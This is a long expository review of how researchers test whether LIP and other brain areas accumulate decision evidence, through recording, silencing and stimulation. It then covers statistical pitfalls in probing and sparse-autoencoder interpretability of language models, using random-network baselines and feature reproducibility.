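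A jump can also reproduce the behavioural results, as an example shows, although they look harder to reproduce. Suppose the signal starts at 0 and jumps once to +1 or −1, with the jump equally likely at any time in the second after integration begins. An upward jump leads to a left choice and a downward jump to a right choice. To match the trials in the mediation analysis, no response comes before 670 milliseconds. From then on, once the signal has jumped, it has the same chance of triggering the response in each millisecond, with an average wait of 200 milliseconds.

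| | Signal at 400 ms | Signal at 550 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that have already jumped | 20% | 35% |
| Choices predicted correctly, guessing if the signal is at 0 | 60% | 68% |
| Mean reaction time for left choices, signal at +1 | 870 ms | 870 ms |
| Mean reaction time for left choices, signal at 0 | 1,046 ms | 1,086 ms |

The signal predicts both choice and reaction time. The later sample predicts them better and makes the earlier one redundant. If the signal is at +1 at 550 milliseconds, the choice will be left and the mean reaction time will be 870 milliseconds, whether the jump came early or late. Any process whose future depends only on its present state passes this test, including both diffusion and this jump.

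The results rule out some kinds of jump. If each response followed its jump after a fixed delay, two trials in which the signal had jumped before 550 milliseconds could still have different reaction times, depending on when it jumped. The sample at 400 milliseconds would then help predict reaction time even after accounting for the later sample. A jump that immediately triggered the eye movement is even easier to rule out, because on these long trials the signal would not yet have moved at 550 milliseconds.

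As with single neurons, the distribution of the signal across trials at a fixed time could distinguish diffusion from the kind of jump that hasn't been ruled out. Diffusion would produce a bell curve, while jumps of this kind would produce clusters at three levels. Steinemann and colleagues do not report this distribution in the paper or its supplementary figures, and they do not fit a stepping model. No reviewer asked for either in the published reviews.

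Spiking noise would blur the clusters, but they might still be detectable. Consistent with the average number of target neurons per session, a hypothetical population could have 19 neurons, each firing at 30 spikes per second until they all jump together to 20 or 40 at some time within 500 milliseconds. In a 50-millisecond window halfway through, their average rate would differ from 30 by more than 20 spikes per second on about 110 of 5,927 trials. If the rate instead diffused with the same variance, it would differ by that much on about 160 trials. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between the two counts, but the real target neurons fired more weakly than those in earlier studies, and a slight error in the assumed noise could hide the gap.

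Other evidence makes a shared jump less likely. If a single strong sample of motion triggered the jump, the monkey would be using extrema detection, and the behavioural tests by Stine and colleagues gave evidence against that strategy. The population recordings alone do not rule out a shared jump. They are stronger evidence that the signal behaves like a decision variable than that it diffuses.

### Single neurons and their sum

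In *Decisions*, a commentary published alongside the study, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) raise a different possibility, that the activity of individual neurons could look like drift-diffusion only when added together, much as a flock of birds can turn smoothly while its members fly in different patterns. Talluri and Nienborg doubt that this would matter for behaviour, as long as the population as a whole follows drift-diffusion.

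If the 19 neurons in the example jumped separately, the variance and correlations of their sum would again match diffusion. The sum's distribution at a fixed time would be close to a bell curve, so even the missing test would not reveal the jumps. The rest of the brain may need only the sum, in which case the jumps don't matter to it. But to explain how neurons store the evidence, researchers have to determine whether each one holds a graded value or switches between a few states.

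In the same study, principal component analysis found the decision signal without help, but did not show which neurons were central to it. Target neurons tended to have high weights, but so did many others. In the ramp-fitted signal, the average target neuron ranked at only the 71st percentile, and Steinemann and colleagues could not reliably identify target neurons by their weights. Yet choice prediction was less accurate without the target neurons and a group that responds to the motion itself than it was with the target neurons alone.

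The team imagines a laboratory with the same recordings but no knowledge of the earlier LIP research. Researchers there could find a low-dimensional drift-diffusion signal and stop. They would learn about the target neurons only if they formed a hypothesis about eye movements and tested it in another task. This is a good argument for starting from a theory, or at least for using population analysis to suggest one, but a theory also limits what researchers look for. Talluri and Nienborg point out that most of the recorded neurons belonged to neither of the groups the team had identified, and that LIP may perform other computations.

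The theory also led the team to look for the accumulator's input. They found 77 neurons that preferred leftward or rightward motion even when the monkey watched passively. During decisions, these neurons began to signal direction about 100 milliseconds before the target neurons signalled the choice. As expected of momentary evidence, their link with the choice did not strengthen over time. Their activity also correlated with later activity in the target neurons, which suggests that LIP may do some of the integration itself.

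This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the decision signal. The correlation was below 0.1, so the motion neurons accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the target neurons' signal. In their reply to the reviewers, Steinemann and colleagues reported that the motion signal, summed over time, became more strongly linked to choice during the trial, as it should, but that its link with reaction time was barely detectable and did not grow. They left this analysis out of the paper because reporting only the favourable half would have been cherry-picking.

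### A change of direction at commitment

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 12 rats that heard clicks from the left and right and turned towards the side with more. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second, and the rats had to keep still until a fixed time, so they could decide well before moving. The team recorded from six frontal and striatal regions, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session.

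Luo and colleagues did not choose a direction in advance. They trained a neural network to find a small set of hidden variables, z, that could reproduce the spikes, together with the rule by which they change:

rate of change of z = F(z, u) + noise

Here u stands for the clicks. Setting u to zero gives the changes the population would make on its own, and the rest is the effect of the clicks. Because the clicks came at random times with gaps between them, the recordings contained information about both.

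Two hidden variables were enough, and they fitted significantly better than one in 21 of the 27 sessions that met the criteria for this analysis. At first the clicks drove almost all of the movement in population activity, along one direction. Later the activity moved mainly under its own dynamics, along a largely perpendicular direction, and the clicks had little effect. The flexible model also described the average firing rates better than a restricted version built to cover three existing theories.

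The team then built a simpler model to estimate when the change occurs. It keeps the drift-diffusion process, including the bound, but gives each neuron one weight before the total reaches the bound and another afterwards. The model identified a time of commitment on 34.7% of trials, and this time varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement.

If the rat commits to a choice at the estimated time, later clicks should not affect that choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials with enough clicks before and after that time. Earlier clicks influenced the choice, but the influence dropped abruptly to zero for later ones. Because the model uses the clicks as well as the spikes to estimate the time, it may tend to place commitment just after clicks that favoured the chosen side, which would exaggerate their influence. This bias would not as easily explain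 why later clicks had no influence. The test covers only 17% of the 55,057 trials, and the time of commitment remains unknown on most of the others.

The two-weight model can also explain why some neurons ramp and others step. If a neuron's weights are equal, its average activity ramps up to the bound. If its weight is small before commitment and large afterwards, its activity resembles a step. Both kinds of neuron can follow the same decision variable, so an even split between them does not imply two decision processes.

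This modifies the simple accumulator so that neurons switch how they represent the total once it reaches the bound. One fixed set of weights would then miss part of the decision. The finding is compatible with the LIP results, because Steinemann and colleagues tested their single direction mostly before commitment, in monkeys that moved as soon as they had decided. The animals, brain regions and tasks also differed.

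### A barrier between the choices

*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* revises the accumulator model. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares and, when ready, touched a target of the colour they chose. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex with 16-channel electrodes.

Their model describes one decision variable, x, that moves over a landscape Φ(x):

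rate of change of x = −D × slope of Φ(x) + noise

D sets the size of the noise, and each neuron has its own curve relating x to its firing rate. Ramping and stepping models usually assume that firing rises or falls steadily with the hidden variable. In this model, a neuron could fire most at an intermediate value of x, which would make its average response irregular even if x moved smoothly.

The researchers fitted the landscape and the curves together. The landscape sloped almost straight down towards the correct choice, with a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. This differs from both the straight slope of ramping and the two barriers of stepping. For easier checkerboards, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher, which fits the monkeys' faster and more accurate responses.

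The team fitted the model to single neurons and to groups recorded together, and got very similar landscapes. A model in which all neurons in a group shared one path on each trial explained the spikes about as well as separate models for each neuron. This bears on the flock problem, because the shared-path model should have done worse if each neuron had jumped at a separate time. In one monkey, the path estimated from the rest of the group also predicted a neuron's spikes better than that neuron's own average firing rate did. In the other monkey, the advantage was not statistically significant.

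The group models predicted the monkeys' choices with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, even though they were fitted without using those choices. They outperformed a standard decoder trained on the choices. These figures cover only the groups for which the fitting procedure converged, 11 of 15 in one monkey and 13 of 15 in the other.

In a simple accumulator, the same evidence changes the total by the same amount, whatever the total already is. Here the change also depends on the current value of x, and errors occur only when noise pushes x over a barrier. The researchers found a similar landscape when they applied their method to a simulated network in which two pools of neurons compete until one wins. However, the checkerboard did not change during the trial, so the experiment does not test how the brain combines successive samples of evidence. The barrier in the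 premotor cortex could also reflect the brain preparing an arm movement after another region has accumulated the evidence.

### When one decision needs two reports

In the standard LIP task, a single direction in neural activity may describe the decision so well only because the monkey uses one eye movement to report both what it decided and when it finished deciding. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) tested this by separating the two reports and recording 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys over 31 sessions.

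The weights that predicted the end of the decision and those that predicted its content were now almost perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other. In the standard task, Steinemann and colleagues had found a similarity of 0.67 between the weights that predicted the time of the eye movement and those fitted to a ramp. The single dimension in LIP therefore seems to depend partly on how the monkey has to report its decision.

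A drift-diffusion model still explained both the choices and the timing of the first eye movement, so the two signals may come from one accumulation process. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the signal for content increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the signal for the end of the decision. The researchers interpret this as one group of neurons passing information to the other, but a common input reaching the two groups at different times could produce the same pattern.

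## Silencing the area that carries the signal

Recordings alone can't show that a monkey uses its LIP activity to decide. Katz, Yates and colleagues tested whether it does by silencing LIP and MT in separate sessions in the same two monkeys (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016). LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT activity did, but only silencing MT made their decisions worse.

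### Choice signals and their removal

The monkeys watched a patch of small striped gratings for about a second. In each of seven 150-millisecond pulses, some of the gratings drifted in one of two opposite directions. The monkeys reported the net direction with an eye movement. Average firing rates in LIP showed the familiar ramps, while rates in MT followed the motion.

The team used choice probability to compare how well activity in the two areas predicted choices. For two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, this is the chance that a neuron fired more on the trial that ended in the choice it favours. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means the neuron always fired more for its favoured choice. The mean was 0.70 for 96 LIP neurons and 0.54 for 90 MT neurons. If spike counts follow bell curves of equal width, the average counts for the two choices differ by 0.74 standard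 deviations in LIP and 0.14 in MT.

Some of this gap may come from the timing of the measurements. According to the methods section, the team counted MT spikes while the motion was on the screen, but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window that ended 100 milliseconds before the eye movement. Most of that window would usually fall after the motion had ended, when a monkey may already be planning where to look. (A figure legend gives the motion period for both areas.)

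Katz and colleagues then infused muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells but spares the fibres that pass between them. Electrodes about a millimetre away confirmed in every session that the neurons had gone quiet, and the team estimated that the silence extended at least 2.5 millimetres from the infusion site. They described the monkeys' choices with the curve

probability of a contralateral choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

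where x is the strength of the motion and "contralateral" means on the opposite side from the brain hemisphere under study. The slope β measures sensitivity, and α measures bias, since it shifts the whole curve sideways.

In six sessions with MT silenced, sensitivity fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the experimenters moved the motion to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the monkeys had not simply become drowsy. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, and the monkeys showed no detectable bias. For motion that an unbiased monkey normally judges correctly 90% of the time, silencing MT would lower accuracy to 67%, while the measured change with LIP silenced would lower it to 89%. The reported statistics are consistent with a true loss of sensitivity of roughly a tenth, but not with one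 close to the loss in MT. The monkeys also gave early and late pulses the same relative weight as before, so they had not switched to leakier integration.

A failed infusion could explain a null result, so the team checked that the infusions had worked by using a task with no correct answer. Two targets flashed briefly, and after a delay the monkey could look at the remembered location of either one. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the infusion about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side landed further from the target. Silencing LIP therefore changed where the monkeys preferred to look but had no detectable effect on their judgements of motion.

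### Moving the stimulus into the affected field

Katz and colleagues had placed one of the choice targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, as is usual in LIP recordings. In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported an experiment that varied whether the affected part of the field contained the targets or the stimulus. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes a task in which the monkey had to look at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, for example, and at a red one if they moved the opposite way.

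Silencing LIP made the monkeys' decisions worse until the drug wore off. The impairment was greater when the stimulus lay in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets did. Freedman concluded that LIP contributes more to interpreting what the animal sees than to choosing where to look, and that the 2016 experiment had examined only that choice.

This is good evidence that some decisions depend on LIP. It is weaker evidence for the accumulation account, because the ramps that the account explains come from neurons whose response fields cover a target. An impairment that is greatest when the stimulus is in the silenced field suggests a role for other LIP neurons, whose response fields cover the stimulus. Those neurons might help the monkey attend to that part of the screen without adding up evidence.

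### A bias that fades while the neurons stay silent

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, including Shadlen, suspected that other neurons had quickly taken over in the earlier experiments, so they silenced more of LIP and tracked the monkeys' behaviour from the first trials onwards. Before silencing the area, they mapped the neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers a target. These were spread over 6 to 10 millimetres of cortex from front to back, more than a small infusion could reach.

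Three monkeys received muscimol at four depths, typically 20 microlitres per session. The average in the experiment by Katz and colleagues was 7.4 microlitres. Jeurissen and colleagues estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as either earlier study did. In a fourth monkey, they used a virus to give LIP neurons a receptor that suppresses their firing when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two of the four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

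In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the contralateral target less often than before. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of trials right when the contralateral target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. It also shrank from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth, the team varied the dose of clozapine between sessions, which could have hidden any such trend.

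Electrodes showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout each session, so the neurons had not recovered. At the end of the session, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side. Their bias in the trained task had faded, but both still strongly preferred the fruit on the unaffected side, so the recovery did not extend to their behaviour in general.

The analysis of how the bias faded within sessions includes only sessions where it was statistically significant in the first 100 trials. This selection exaggerates the decline, because some of those early biases will have been large by chance. But chance would produce a sudden drop after trial 100, not a gradual fade over several hundred trials, and the trend was very strong in three of the four monkeys. The effect on sensitivity was less clear. Sensitivity fell significantly in one monkey, and in another only when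 the team combined several sessions.

### Whether the 2016 experiment missed the same effect

Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation and found none. Accuracy and bias stayed steady within sessions, even in running averages of 40 trials. In 13 of the 21 sessions, the monkeys also worked during the infusion, and their performance did not dip as the drug took effect. The effect of silencing also showed no sign of wearing off over successive sessions. In six further sessions, the team placed both targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere represents, which should have made it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to help, but they again saw no clear change.

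These checks are good evidence against a large bias at the start of every session, but weaker evidence against a bias that shrinks over days. Suppose the bias fades steadily to zero over 500 trials within each session, and its starting size drops from one session to the next by a quarter of its first-day value. Over ten sessions of 409 trials, the median length in the 2016 experiment, the bias would average only about 15% of its initial size, and an analysis that pools sessions could easily miss it.

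The amount of silenced tissue may matter more. Katz and colleagues saw no link between dose and behaviour, but their largest dose was 80 micrograms, while a typical session in the later experiment used about 160. Jeurissen and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which cooling a larger stretch of posterior parietal cortex, including LIP, produced striking biases. In one of their own sessions, they infused only 8 microlitres, close to the average in the earlier experiment, and saw no bias. The small volume may explain this, but it was that monkey's fourth session, and the monkey may have largely compensated by then.

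They also suggest that the monkeys had little reason to integrate in the 2016 task because the gratings were conspicuous. This is less convincing, because Hyafil and colleagues found that monkeys did combine the pulses in a similar task, and Katz and colleagues saw no impairment in two sessions with ordinary moving dots.

The results of the two experiments differ mainly in the first few hundred trials. In both, a practised monkey could make normal decisions about motion with a large part of LIP silent in one hemisphere, but it still favoured one side when there was no correct answer.

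Researchers who learn that an effect can be short-lived may reanalyze old null results and find such an effect. *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions* reports an example in rats choosing between a certain reward and a gamble. The researchers first concluded that silencing parietal cortex had no significant effect. After learning of a short-lived effect elsewhere, they looked again and found a bias towards the certain reward early in the sessions. They advise caution because they had searched for a definition of "early" that would make the result significant. If a researcher tries five independent definitions when there is no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% threshold is 23%.

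### Parietal and frontal cortex in rats

*Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (Erlich, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar mismatch between signal and effect in rats. The rats had to turn towards the side with more clicks, as in the task that Luo and colleagues later used. Researchers had already recorded ramping neurons during this task in both the posterior parietal cortex and the frontal orienting fields, a region that helps plan turning movements.

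Silencing parietal cortex had little effect on the rats' performance in this task. With one side silenced, the rats showed a bias of about 4%, which was not statistically significant, and with both sides silenced, their accuracy fell by 3.6%. Doses several times larger did not increase the bias. Yet silencing one side strongly biased the rats on trials that had no clicks and rewarded either choice, even when these were mixed with ordinary trials in the same sessions.

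Erlich and colleagues also considered whether the rats compensated over days. The first group showed a small bias in the first session, as the monkeys later did, so the team repeated the experiment in two new groups. These had no such bias even on the first day. This is stronger evidence against compensation between sessions than a trend across sessions in the same animals would be.

The rats still seem to use parietal cortex a little. When the team silenced the frontal area on both sides, also silencing parietal cortex on one side produced a bias of 15%. The frontal signal may normally override a weak parietal influence on the choice. Silencing one area at a time could not have revealed this influence.

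Silencing the frontal area on one side had a much larger effect, producing a bias of 52%. The rats' accuracy fell to chance on even the easiest trials that called for a contralateral turn. If the drug had pushed the running total towards one side by a fixed amount, the rats should still have done well on those trials, because the difference in clicks would have outweighed the push. The best-fitting model left the accumulation intact and reversed about half of the contralateral choices after the rat had made them.

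The effect of silencing both sides of the frontal area looked more like damage to an accumulator. Only recent clicks affected the choice, and the fitted time constant fell from about 0.8 seconds to 0.24. But this would also happen if another region accumulated the total, the frontal area only passed it on, and other routes to the movement carried only recent evidence. Erlich and colleagues favour this explanation. The frontal area thus carries an accumulation signal and strongly affects the decision, but probably does not do the accumulating.

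Results from other tasks make it hard to generalise about parietal cortex. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* reports that mice need parietal cortex while they view the stimulus in a visual task. The researchers suggest that its importance may depend on the sense involved, and cite a rat experiment in which silencing it impaired judgements of visual but not auditory rates. Erlich and colleagues offer another explanation, that the drug used in such experiments may have spread to neighbouring visual areas.

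The effect of silencing could also depend on whether the animal controls when it responds. In the experiments by Katz, Jeurissen, Erlich and their colleagues, animals responded on cue. *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* reports a task in which rats had to respond when they detected a change, so they chose when to decide. Silencing parietal cortex roughly halved the odds that they would detect a change, but it also reduced false alarms. The drop in both suggests that the rats became less ready to respond, and does not by itself show that they processed the evidence less well.

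### Adding activity to LIP

Electrical stimulation avoids some of the problems of slow-acting drugs. Hanks and colleagues stimulated 24 sites in LIP on a random half of the trials, so the monkeys had no long stretch of altered activity to adapt to. Stimulation shifted the two monkeys' choices as much as adding 2.1% and 1.0% coherent motion towards the target in the neurons' response field. It also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices of the other. When a monkey only had to look at a single target, stimulation did not change the timing of its eye movement, so the effect was not purely motor.

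In an earlier experiment, stimulating MT had affected choices far more than stimulating LIP did. Among sites with similar effects on reaction time, the effect on choices was equivalent to 11.1% coherence for MT and 1.6% for LIP. A possible explanation comes from the drift-diffusion model, in which extra activity could either add to the evidence at each moment, which changes the drift, or add a fixed amount to the running total. Hanks and colleagues fitted a version of the model that allowed both effects to data from one monkey that had been stimulated in both areas.

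| Area stimulated | Change in momentary evidence | Fixed addition to the running total |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 9.3% coherence | −1.2% of the distance to the bound |
| LIP | 0.5% coherence | 16.9% of the distance to the bound |

The amount that stimulating MT added directly to the total was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and so was the change in evidence from stimulating LIP. So stimulating MT acted like stronger motion, while stimulating LIP acted like a head start, which has less effect on choices because it does not grow during the trial.

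This is the most specific causal evidence that LIP activity is related to a running total, but it is weaker evidence that LIP does the adding. If LIP integrated by feeding its activity back into itself, as in many models of neural integrators, the extra spikes might accumulate and act like a change in drift. A fixed head start is at least as compatible with LIP receiving the total from elsewhere and passing it on. Katz and colleagues also point out that current can activate connected areas, so the effect may not come from LIP alone.

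### What the logic allows

The common description of silencing as a test of necessity and stimulation as a test of sufficiency overstates what these experiments can show. A null result from silencing shows that the animal can do the task without the silenced tissue, under those conditions and after however much time it has had to adapt. The tissue may normally contribute nothing, or other neurons may have taken over its role, as components of an artificial network can also do. Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity" and cite an experiment in which briefly suppressing MT neurons with light biased decisions for only a short time. MT's causal role in this kind of task is well established, but a researcher who looked only after the bias had faded could have wrongly concluded that MT had no such role.

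A positive result also has several explanations. Suppose a downstream area estimates the evidence for each choice by averaging a parietal and a frontal signal. The motion favours "left", so both signals for "left" are at 40 spikes per second and both signals for "right" are at 30. Silencing the parietal neurons for "left" reduces the average for "left" to 20, and the animal wrongly chooses "right". If the downstream area learns to use only the frontal signal for "left", its estimate returns to 40 and the bias disappears.

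This would reproduce the fading bias wherever the evidence accumulates. The parietal neurons could add up evidence in parallel with the frontal ones, or receive a copy of the frontal total. They could even carry no information about the motion. If all the parietal neurons fired at a steady 35, the averages would be 37.5 for "left" and 32.5 for "right", and silencing the parietal neurons for "left" would again reduce the "left" average to 20. The bias that Jeurissen and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that LIP influences these decisions, but weak evidence that it supplies the accumulated total.

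A loss of sensitivity would be harder to explain by a steady background signal. But even it would not show that LIP integrates, as the example of MT makes clear. Suddenly silencing an area can also disturb other areas that need its input to keep their activity normal but do not rely on it for information. Jeurissen and colleagues cite work from 2015 showing that an animal can lose an ability this way even though the silenced tissue is not responsible for it.

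*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to combine recording with silencing. The researchers silenced local spikes in MT and in another visual area, V4, and measured choice probability in local field potentials before and after. These potentials are slow voltage changes that partly reflect input from other areas. A choice signal that survives the silencing can't come from the local spikes. The same approach in LIP could help show whether the area receives its decision signal from elsewhere.

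Briefly silencing an area in the middle of a trial could test more directly whether it integrates evidence. If the area holds the only running total, the animal should lose the evidence so far but still be able to use what comes afterwards. Erlich and colleagues report that their laboratory did such a test in rats, using light to silence the frontal area on one side. Silencing it during the clicks, well before the signal to move, did not affect the rats' choices, which is evidence against the area being the accumulator. Muscimol lasts for a whole session, so the LIP experiments that used it could not distinguish losing a stored total from losing the route between that total and the eye movement.

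## Reading an artificial network: what probes and features show

A neuroscientist who records from LIP samples a small fraction of its neurons and can only roughly estimate their firing rates from their spikes. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every activation exactly and run the same input repeatedly. This makes it much easier to find a signal that tracks some property of the input, and researchers find such signals even in networks with random weights.

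### Training a probe

To train a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs a network on film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, and records the activations a₁ to aₙ at one layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If the score is above zero, the probe predicts "positive". Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews not used in training. Steinemann and colleagues used the same kind of weighted sum to combine the activity of many LIP neurons into one signal.

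If the probe is accurate on new reviews, the layer contains information about sentiment in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This supports a representation claim but not a causal one, because later layers may weight the activations differently from the probe. For example, a layer might have two activations, one that tracks sentiment and one that tracks review length. If the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 3, the output can't depend on the sentiment signal, but a probe can still decode sentiment from the first activation.

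A poor result is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or stored in a form the probe can't read. Suppose a network that adds on a twelve-hour clock stores each hour as an angle, using one activation for the sine and one for the cosine. A linear probe trained to predict the hour as a number from 0 to 11 would explain only 63% of the variation in the hour, although the two activations identify it exactly. A more flexible probe would recover the hour fully, but a very flexible probe can compute the answer from raw information about the input, even if the network doesn't.

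### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotion. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 places with no real relationship would produce about 50 false positives.

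Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on artificial networks has similar problems. They gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and found components of its activity that correlated weakly with sentiment. They do not expect these correlations to survive a correction. But a probe can also beat guessing by a wide margin in a random network, and correcting for multiple tests would not remove that result.

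Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Result against 100 randomised copies |
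|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | The final layers clearly better |

In the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a large margin. Probes on the random networks probably did as well because those networks still give each word its own vector, which is meaningless but fixed. The average over a sentence then contains a trace of each word, and the probe can learn that the trace of "terrible" goes with negative reviews. In that case, the network only passes on which words occurred, and the probe learns how they relate to sentiment.

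BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a modest difference. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the early and late layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the individual words, and it remains after a pass through random layers.

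For the place names, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. By the end of the network, random layers had reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers had slightly improved it. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which measures how reliable the difference is rather than how large. A gain of 10 percentage points would equal 25 standard deviations if the random copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The evidence that the layers compute something about geography is the trained layers' gain over the random ones, not the probe's full score, because most of that score is available from the word vectors alone.

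Some researchers might blame the failures on particular methods and expect better ones to fix them. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on a probe's flexibility, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm, which research should aim to discover. Méloux and colleagues don't reject this view, but point out that the evidence would still have to single out that algorithm, a requirement known in the decision debate as identifiability.

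A comparison with random networks tests whether training added something that the probe detects, but it can't show alone that the network uses it. The layer with two activations would pass this test if training had produced the sentiment signal, even though nothing later in the network uses that signal.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only properties that the researcher has thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has a dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ, usually many more than there are activations, and rebuilds each pattern of activity a from a few of them:

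a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The strengths f depend on the input, and nearly all of them are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for choosing the strengths so that the rebuilt activity is as close as possible to the original. One common design keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If k is 32 and the dictionary is 64 times as wide as the layer, a layer of 4,096 activations has 262,144 possible features, of which at most 32 are active at once.

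The usual reason for having so many features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. If 31 other features are active at strength 1, they disturb the reading of a given feature by about 0.09, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 others active, the disturbance would be about 0.5. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, which is why the autoencoder is trained to find sparse descriptions.

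Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have a language model write a short description of each feature, such as "names of rivers", based on passages that strongly activate it. To test the description, they give a language model passages with certain words marked and ask it to judge whether those words activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Choice probability in the LIP experiments is calculated the same way. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but again it does not show whether the network uses the feature.

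### Features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions. The results for the largest model were as follows.

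| Version of the network | Vector for each word | Other weights | Scores of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random | Similar to trained |
| Partly re-randomised | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Random | Random | Similar to trained |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance |

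The control has all the trained weights except the word vectors, yet its features are nearly impossible to describe because the same word enters the network as a different vector each time. The random networks are untrained, but each word keeps the same vector. Giving each word a consistent vector therefore seems to be enough for high scores.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way, and the features mostly detected one word or a few. The autoencoders had found different kinds of features in the trained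 and random networks, but the standard scores did not show the difference.

Random networks may carry over more than the identity of words. Suppose the input to a layer is sparse in the sense that a = Dz, where z contains many possible features, few of them active, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wa = (WD)z

The same sparse features z remain, with new directions WD, so an autoencoder could find them again. Heap and colleagues made this argument for a single matrix and used simulations for networks with nonlinear steps. In those simulations, the outputs of random networks also looked sparser than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The features could therefore come from the structure of language, or the random network could partly create them. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

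Sparse autoencoders have done better in other comparisons. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which description scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and the random versions of their own smallest models also scored relatively low. In another experiment, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks that process chess games than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork may not correspond to anything simple and rare in the input, so a random network has less input structure to preserve. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that the features of trained networks reflect learned computation, not that those features are meaningless.

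### Whether the same features come back

If features were the network's own units, autoencoders that start from different random values should find the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that they often don't. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. The design that keeps the k largest strengths, which Heap and colleagues also used, depended more on the random start than an older design did.

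The other 70% could still be real features. If the layer had 440,000 features and each autoencoder found a random 131,000 of them, about 30% of one dictionary would appear in the other.

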